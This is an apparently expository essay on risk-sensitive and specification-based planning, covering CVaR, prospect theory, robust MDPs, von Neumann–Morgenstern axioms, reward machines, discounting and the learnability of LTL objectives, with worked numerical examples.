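The entropic measure is consistent with expected utility. Because the logarithm is increasing, ranking policies by this measure is the same as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(βZ), a utility function that penalises large losses more than proportionally. With the client's losses, Fast ranks below Parked once β exceeds about 0.017. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to explore three rooms as evenly as possible but may break down on the way to the third. The best policy under the measure is to try to reach the third room when β is small and to move back and forth between the other two when β is large.

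CVaR violates independence. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with payoffs, where higher is better. One strategy always yields 5. Another yields 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 5 over the worst 20% of cases, because the second yields nothing in half of those cases and 10 in the other half. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 5% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 5 and a 45% chance of 10. The CVaR is then (0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 5)/0.2 = 3.75. Independence requires a mixture of two equally good strategies to be as good as either, but here the mixture is worse.

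This happens because the cases that count as "the worst 20%" change with the mixture. Someone who uses CVaR therefore values a payoff of 5 differently depending on what else might have happened. This may be acceptable in finance, where a firm must hold enough capital for a bad year and so wants to know how bad such a year is. It is harder to justify for the hospital, which can express a preference for Parked over Fast by giving a collision a utility below −24, without letting the badness of a collision depend on the rest of the lottery.

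### Model checkers that allow for human attitudes to risk

Prospect theory departs from expected utility differently, by replacing probabilities with decision weights. In its later form, cumulative prospect theory, people usually give too much weight to small probabilities of extreme outcomes and too little to large ones. This could explain why many people prefer a 1% chance of $100 to a sure $1, but prefer a sure loss of $1 to a 1% chance of losing $100.

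*Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* (Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2018) was an early attempt to bring the theory into probabilistic verification. It applied the theory's weighting function at every step of an MDP and used an approximate method to search for good policies. In one test, on a 50 × 50 grid with 300 obstacles, the resulting policy hit an obstacle in 6 of 500 simulated runs, compared with 41 for a policy that minimised expected cost. It took longer routes, with an average cost on successful runs of 57.6 instead of 38.1.

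The safer policy incurred about 19.5 more units of cost per run and had 0.07 fewer crashes, or roughly 280 units per crash avoided, while the experiment set the cost of a crash at 50. An ordinary planner that set the cost of a crash well above 280 would also choose the safer policy over the other one, so the result doesn't show that safe planning requires prospect theory.

Weighting at every step also makes the score unreliable as a measure of P(φ). In a test on a protocol for reaching agreement by random coin flips, the highest probability of ending with coins that disagree was 0.016, but the weighted score was 0.212. Weighting at every step can also change the ranking. With the weighting function they used, w(p) = exp(−0.5(−ln p)^0.9), and no other adjustment, a single step that succeeds with probability 0.5 scores 0.698. Two steps in a row that each succeed with probability 0.71 score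 only 0.826² = 0.683, although their overall probability of success is higher, at 0.504. Applying the function once, to the overall probability of success, could not cause this reversal, and neither could Buchak's risk function.

In the same year, Křetínský and Meggendorfer proved that a planner can efficiently maximise CVaR for a single quantity, but that limits on the CVaR of several quantities at once make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. A planner that must keep both an average and a CVaR above given levels may need to choose its strategy at random, as with a limit on collision probability. In their example, no deterministic strategy reaches an average of 6 while keeping the average over the worst 5% of cases at 2 or more, but a 3:1 random mixture of two strategies does.

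*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) applies prospect theory to a policy's whole distribution of outcomes instead of to each step. Its method first works out which combinations of probabilities the available policies can achieve, then searches those for the highest score, to any required precision. Because prospect theory weights probabilities nonlinearly, the best policy may have to randomise. In the paper's example, a person with a coupon can take a safe bet, with a 95% chance of winning €20, or pay €5 for a risky one, with a 51% chance of a net gain of €50, a 5% chance of breaking even and a 44% chance of losing the €5. The risky bet has the higher average, €23.30 against €19, but prospect theory with standard settings scores the safe bet higher, at 11.07 against 10.19. Under the same theory, someone with two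 coupons would take each bet once.

Expected utility theory can explain a preference for the safe bet. If utility is √(net gain + €5), the safe bet has an expected utility of 4.86 and the risky one 3.89. Brihaye and colleagues say the theory cannot explain this preference, but their comparison uses a utility that is linear in money. Their stronger argument for prospect theory is that it fits many experiments. This supports using it to predict what people will do, for instance when a robot shares a corridor with them, but a hospital that wants few collisions has no reason to build people's typical errors about small probabilities into its own planner.

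### The worst case over a set of models

All of these scores assume that the model's probabilities are right. If an engineer knows only that the true model is one of several, a common approach is to score each policy by its lowest P(φ) over those models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a robot on a map of hexagonal cells. A forward move succeeds with probability 0.8. Because the robot doesn't know its exact position within its cell, a successful move may take it to either of two cells, with unknown probabilities. They call a policy robust at level β if it satisfies the formula with probability at least β whatever the unknown probabilities are, and they show how to find the policy with the highest guaranteed probability.

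The worst-case probability is not linear in mixtures either. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad state, and the second has these probabilities swapped. Suppose the engineer knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Each action then has a worst-case probability of 0.1 of reaching the good state. Choosing between them with a fair coin reaches it with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. The mixture is therefore much better than either action, whereas with CVaR a mixture of two equally good options was worse than either.

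Unlike thresholds, this departure from independence has a well-known axiomatic justification. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler considered options whose chances depend on an unknown state of the world, which here is the true model. They kept completeness, transitivity and continuity, and added that an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. They replaced independence with two weaker conditions:

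- Mixing two options with the same third option preserves their ranking if the third option's chances are the same in every state. For example, an even mixture with a policy known to pass with probability 0.9 turns worst cases of 0.6 and 0.7 into 0.75 and 0.8.
- Mixing two equally good options never makes the result worse. The coin toss between the two actions is an extreme case, since it removes the uncertainty about p altogether.

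Together with a condition that rules out total indifference, these axioms imply that preferences rank options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions on the states. Suppose the states are the possible models, and the set includes, for each model, the distribution that gives it probability 1. If utility is 1 for satisfying φ and 0 for violating it, the lowest expected utility is the worst-case P(φ) over the models.

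Whether a coin toss helps depends on when p is settled. If p is a fixed property of the floor, the coin protects against it. If p stands for a person who reacts after seeing what the robot does, that person can make either action succeed with probability only 0.1, so the coin is no better than a fixed choice. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) assumes the second case, where the environment chooses the probabilities after the agent has acted. It proves that planning with such a model is equivalent to playing a game against an opponent. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given probability is no harder than solving well-studied games of this type if the agent sees the full state, but it is undecidable if the agent sees only part of the state.

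CVaR is a kind of worst case, which is one of the links between risk-averse and robust planning that Grand-Clément covers. CVaR at 5% equals the highest average loss an opponent could cause by multiplying the probability of each run by at most 20, while keeping the total probability at 1. For Fast, the opponent raises the chance of a collision from 0.04 to 0.8, so the CVaR is 0.8 × 21 = 16.8.

The axioms do not specify which models belong in the set, and the ranking of policies can depend on that choice. Suppose one policy satisfies φ with probability 0.99 in nine models and 0.90 in a tenth, and another does so with probability 0.91 in all ten. Worst-case scoring favours the second policy, even if the tenth model is very unlikely and was included only for thoroughness. An engineer who could assign the tenth model a probability below about 0.89 would do better on average with the first. Worst-case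 scoring is most reasonable when an opponent is trying to make the system fail, or when the set is narrow enough that its worst model is plausible.

### Whether people treat chances linearly

Paying participants in chances of a fixed prize is meant to make them risk-neutral, and economists have tested whether it does. Each lottery ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of the prize, so a sure 50 tickets and an even chance of 20 or 80 both give a 50% chance. Anyone who wants the prize and combines the probabilities correctly should be indifferent between the two, however risk-averse they are about money. As with ranking policies by P(φ), this indifference doesn't require the independence axiom, provided people combine the two stages into a single probability. The experiments therefore test whether people combine chances as the calculation of P(φ) does.

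In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used this form of payment to study bargaining. Two players had to agree on how to divide the tickets, or neither got anything. Each player's tickets counted towards that player's own prize. When the players knew only the value of their own prize, they tended to divide the tickets about equally. When both knew that one prize was larger, the player with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets. In standard bargaining theory, this information should make no difference, because only each player's chance of winning matters. The players still cared how their winnings compared, even though the payment scheme may have removed the effect of their attitudes to risk in money.

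In *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior, but Binary Lotteries Do Even Worse* (1999), Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink tested the scheme by asking participants to choose between lotteries and put values on them. They paid one group in tickets and another in money, and the group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. The gap was larger when participants had easy access to each lottery's average and a measure of its spread, so difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain it.

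Glenn Harrison, Jimmy Martínez-Correa and Todd Swarthout reported a more favourable result in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013). Each participant made one choice and was paid for it. This design avoids an assumption close to independence, which is needed to interpret each choice separately when people make many choices and the experimenter pays for one at random. Participants were generally risk-averse when the lotteries paid money, and paying in tickets moved their choices significantly towards risk neutrality. The effect also appeared when participants made several choices and were paid for one of them.

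The two tests used different tasks, and a shift towards risk neutrality can fall short of full neutrality, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that people come closest to treating chances linearly when the choice is simple, and that the scheme can't be relied on in longer or more complicated tasks. That is a reason for care when an engineer asks clients to judge mixtures of probabilities, but a weak reason for someone who cares only about passing to abandon P(φ). A participant who takes a sure 45 tickets instead of an even chance of 20 or 80 lowers the chance of the prize from 50% to 45% without gaining anything else.

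## From a utility over whole runs to step-by-step rewards

The case for maximising P(φ) assumes a designer picks a policy once, for a whole run. But a robot picks an action at every step, and its run may have no last step. A plan that looks best at the start might look wrong halfway through. A system that learns from a reward after every step might also have no way to learn a utility defined over the whole run.

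### Sticking to the plan

A plan that maximises P(φ) at the start goes on maximising it. Let h be a history that the run reaches with positive probability. Then

P(φ) = P(h) · P(φ | h) + P(not h) · P(φ | not h),

where "not h" covers every run that begins differently. If another way of continuing from h gave a higher P(φ | h), the robot could adopt it after h and change nothing else, and P(φ) would rise. That is impossible if the policy already has the highest P(φ). In the task model, for example, the best four-step plan turns to the risky procedure after a failure, and a planner that starts afresh at that point, with two steps left, makes the same choice.

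The same argument works for any utility over whole runs, because an average over runs always splits in this way. It can fail for scores that are not averages. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high total reward but subtracts a penalty for variance. It receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between another 0 and another 1. If the penalty is three times the variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of whatever came first, which guarantees a total of 1 and so a score of 1. Always choosing 1 averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. But once the agent has received a 1, no uncertainty remains, so if it recalculates, it will abandon its plan and take another 1 for a total of 2.

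### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers it receives after each step. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of such rewards. Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences the hypothesis is true for.

If rewards can depend on the entire history, the hypothesis is trivially true for anyone who obeys the vNM axioms. If the reward for step t after history h is u(h·t) − u(h), the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. It is harder to determine when rewards can depend on only the latest step, meaning the latest observation and action.

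The answer requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery that begins with step t and continues with a history drawn from A. The axiom requires that every step t has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B, the mixture

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B

is exactly as good as

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

Taking expected utilities on both sides and rearranging gives

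u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

So putting t in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, an agent with an even chance of two histories does not mind which of them starts with t, even though t delays the rest of that history. Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. For any history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

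Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy all five axioms exactly when such an r and γ exist. The multiplier γ(t) can vary by step from 0, where nothing after the step matters, to 1, where the future counts in full. If γ(t) could also exceed 1, the fifth axiom would be equivalent to memorylessness, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state as the rule that the past never changes how someone ranks possible futures.

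### Three formulas

Two common formulas fit the recursion.

| Formula | Utility of a finite history | Most steps | The step that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G *safe* | 0 if every step is safe, −1 otherwise | r = 0, γ = 1 | Unsafe step: r = −1, γ = 0 |
| F *goal* | 1 if some step reaches the goal, 0 otherwise | r = 0, γ = 1 | Goal step: r = 1, γ = 0 |

For "always safe", a run naturally gets utility 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. The empty history would then have utility 1, because it contains no unsafe step, but the recursion requires it to have utility 0. Subtracting 1 from every utility fixes this without changing any preference. The expected total reward is then P(G *safe*) − 1. For "eventually goal", which needs no subtraction, it is P(F *goal*).

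The formula F *a* ∧ F *b* ("eventually a and eventually b") does not fit the recursion. Let (a) be the history with one step at a, and (b) the history with one step at b. Neither visits both places, so both have utility 0. Adding a step at a to the front of each gives a·(b), which has utility 1, and a·(a), which has utility 0. The recursion would need r(a) + γ(a) · 0 to equal both 1 and 0, so no choice of r and γ works.

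This designer's preferences come from a utility over histories, so they satisfy all four vNM axioms. They violate only the fifth axiom, because the value of visiting b depends on whether the robot has already visited a. Bowling and colleagues find the same problem in an older example, in which a designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in two states. The right action in one state then depends on what the agent does in the other.

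### Remembering the automaton's state

The automaton from model checking fixes this failure. For F *a* ∧ F *b* it has four states: neither place visited, only *a*, only *b*, and both. If each observation includes the automaton's state, the formula becomes "eventually reach the state *both*", which has the same form as F *goal*. The reward is 1 on the step that enters that state and 0 on every other step.

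*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the general device, called a reward machine. It has finitely many internal states, updates its state after each step, and gives a reward that depends on both the step and its state. In the product of the machine and the environment, rewards depend only on the current step. A policy for the product is a policy for the original robot that also tracks the machine's state, and it gets the same expected reward.

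For the dock specification, the machine can use the automaton's states. It can give a reward of 1 for docking on time and −1 for a collision after docking, and stop at the first collision or missed deadline. A run that satisfies φ has a total reward of 1. A run that docks and later hits someone gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a run that hits someone before docking or misses the deadline also gets 0. The expected total is therefore P(φ).

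For requirements on an accumulating quantity, the state must include a running total instead. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add to each state a "stock", the reward so far plus a starting amount. In Xu and Mannor's game, the best plan plays safe after a gain and takes the risk after a loss. If the state includes the total, a planner can find this plan by working backwards from the last choice.

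Working backwards like this is called dynamic programming. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that, if it keeps track of the running total, it can maximise the expected value of any function of the final total, including step functions, when the process ends within a fixed number of steps and rewards are undiscounted. They note that earlier work shows it can do this only for linear and exponential utilities without the running total. Money already in hand adds the same amount to every option's expected utility under a linear utility and multiplies it by the same factor under an exponential one, so it never changes the ranking. It can change the ranking under a square-root utility, where someone with nothing prefers a sure £2 to an even chance of £5 or nothing, but the same person with £100 prefers the gamble.

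For discounted runs that never end, their guarantee requires that any change in the discounted total changes the utility by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A step utility breaks this condition. In their counterexample, an agent can collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive nothing. Its utility is 1 if its discounted total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Waiting one step and then collecting is always as good as collecting now, so a planner that compares options one step at a time may wait forever.

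### Discounting

Many learning algorithms with guarantees use a constant discount factor γ below 1, but the multipliers in the table above are 1 until the formula is settled. Replacing them with 0.99 can change the best policy.

Suppose a quick route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. A slow route has a 0.001 chance of reaching the goal at each step, so it succeeds eventually with probability 1. P(F *goal*) favours the slow route. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the quick route scores 0.9 and the slow one

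0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the slow route's score to about 0.91, just enough to rank first. But if its chance of reaching the goal at each step were 0.0001, it would score only 0.50.

Alur and colleagues prove that for "eventually goal", whatever reward machine and discount below 1 the designer fixes in advance, there are transition probabilities under which the highest-scoring policy does not maximize the probability of reaching the goal. The result holds even if the rewards can depend on the entire history, and a similar proof covers "always safe". It is consistent with the recursion of Bowling and colleagues, which allows a multiplier of exactly 1.

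The same gap appears when a policy changes slightly. A robot beside a stairwell that never enters it satisfies G *safe* with probability 1. If the robot enters it with probability 0.001 at each time step, P(G *safe*) is 0, but with γ = 0.99 the expected discounted penalty is only about 0.09. Subramani and colleagues prove more generally that discounted reward machines always score nearly identical policies nearly equally, so they cannot express some rankings that LTL can. Ordinary rewards can also express rankings that LTL cannot, such as a strict order over three deterministic policies in an environment without chance. Each of those policies produces a single run, which has a value of 0 or 1 under an LTL formula.

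Long-run average reward works better for these formulas. The machine for "eventually goal" gives a reward of 1 at every step from the goal onwards, so a run's average tends to 1 if it reaches the goal and is 0 otherwise. The machine for "always safe" gives 1 at every step until the first unsafe one.

### Requirements that no finite history settles

A finite history can show that a robot has reached a goal or has been unsafe. But no finite history can show whether a run satisfies G F *kitchen*, which requires the robot to keep returning to the kitchen forever, because the robot could still go on to satisfy or violate it.

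Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite run as the limit of the utilities of its first T steps. For G F *kitchen*, no score on finite histories has the right limit, even if it depends on the whole history. Suppose a score tended to 1 on every run that satisfies the formula and to 0 on every other run. We could keep the robot in the kitchen until the score passed 2/3, which must happen because staying there forever satisfies the formula. We could then keep it out until the score dropped below 1/3, and repeat. The robot would return to the kitchen infinitely often, but its score would never converge. The run has utility 1 and P(G F *kitchen*) is well defined, but no running total of rewards converges to the right utility on every run.

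An average reward can select the right policy without converging to the utility. But if the machine simply gives a reward of 1 for each step in the kitchen, the average can select the wrong policy. Suppose one route leads with probability 0.9 to a place where the robot is in the kitchen every second step, and otherwise to a dead end. Another always leads to a long patrol that passes through the kitchen once every 100 steps. The first route has the higher average reward, 0.45 against 0.01, but it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, while the second satisfies it with probability 1.

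Alur and colleagues show that every reward machine defined only by the formula's propositions has this defect. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, so one can stretch the patrol until its average reward is almost as low as that of never visiting the kitchen. A slightly risky route to constant visits then scores higher than the patrol. Their proof leaves open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could work without knowledge of the transition probabilities.

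*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that every LTL formula φ has a reward machine with finite memory such that maximising the machine's long-run average reward also maximises P(φ), whatever the transition probabilities are. The same holds for the wider class of requirements that automata on infinite runs can check. Rewards that ignore the past cannot do this in general.

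Alur and colleagues describe another method, which turns the unending requirement into a single event. Each time the automaton passes through an accepting state, the run ends in a win with a small probability 1 − λ. A run that would pass through accepting states forever wins with probability 1. One that would do so only finitely often might also win, so λ has to be close enough to 1. With λ = 0.99, a robot that visits the kitchen 100 times and then never again wins 63% of the time, and with λ = 0.999 it wins about 10% of the time. How close λ must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Shao likewise objects that users cannot tell how to set the key parameters of existing algorithms with optimality guarantees, and also that these algorithms need too many samples. His own algorithm, which he also proves optimal, needs fewer.

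### What samples can establish

A correct reward does not ensure that an agent can learn from it in reasonable time. In 2021 two groups independently proved limits on such learning under a demanding standard called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). An algorithm meets this standard if, in every environment, it has a high probability of finding a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

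Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show that this is possible for an LTL formula exactly when a fixed number of steps always settles it. Their basic example amounts to a robot with two levers. On each pull, one lever opens the way to the goal with probability p, and the other traps the robot forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that has seen nothing happen can only guess which lever is which. To be right with probability 0.95, it needs at least

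log(2 × 0.05) / log(1 − p)

samples, which is about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be any positive number, no fixed number of samples is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran published algorithms on this problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

By this test, F≤10 *dock* is learnable but G ¬*hit* is not, so the dock specification as a whole isn't learnable either. "Dock within 10 minutes and hit nobody for 24 hours" is learnable.

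Alur and colleagues prove the impossibility for safety requirements, and their proof shows why such requirements are hard. Suppose a robot can settle in either of two places, one safe and the other with a tiny chance of disaster at each step. Settling in the safe place satisfies G *safe* with probability 1, and settling in the other satisfies it with probability 0, however small the danger. A tiny error in the estimated probabilities can therefore turn the best policy into the worst. A discounted score avoids this problem. With γ = 0.99 and a one-in-a-million danger per step, the expected penalty for settling in the wrong place is about 0.0001. Discounted rewards are easier to learn partly because disasters in the distant future barely affect the score.

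Both proofs assume that the learner knows nothing in advance about the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues list ways around the result, and one is to drop that assumption. For example, if the learner knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, then a lever that can have an effect has less than a 1% chance of showing none in 459 pulls. Another way is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that learning can converge to the best P(φ) as the number of samples grows without limit, which answers another of Alur and colleagues' open questions. However, an engineer cannot use this guarantee to decide when to stop training.

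These limits give no reason to reject the preference that P(φ) represents. The vNM axioms concern how someone ranks lotteries with known probabilities, and anyone who knew which of the two places was safe could choose between them easily. The learner lacks that knowledge, but it can still use P(φ) to choose if it has beliefs to average over. Suppose it starts with even odds about which place is safe, knows that the other has a 0.001 chance of disaster per step, and spends 1,000 steps in one of them without harm. The chance that it is in the safe place is now about 73%, so staying satisfies G *safe* with probability 0.73 and moving with probability 0.27. No amount of data can provide a guarantee that holds whatever the learner believed at the start.

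If an engineer still wants a requirement that a robot can learn with a guarantee, the simplest way to get one is to add a time limit. But with a limit of 24 hours, a collision in the twenty-fifth hour doesn't violate the requirement. The limit should therefore be based on how long the robot will be in service, even if learning then requires more samples than the engineer has.
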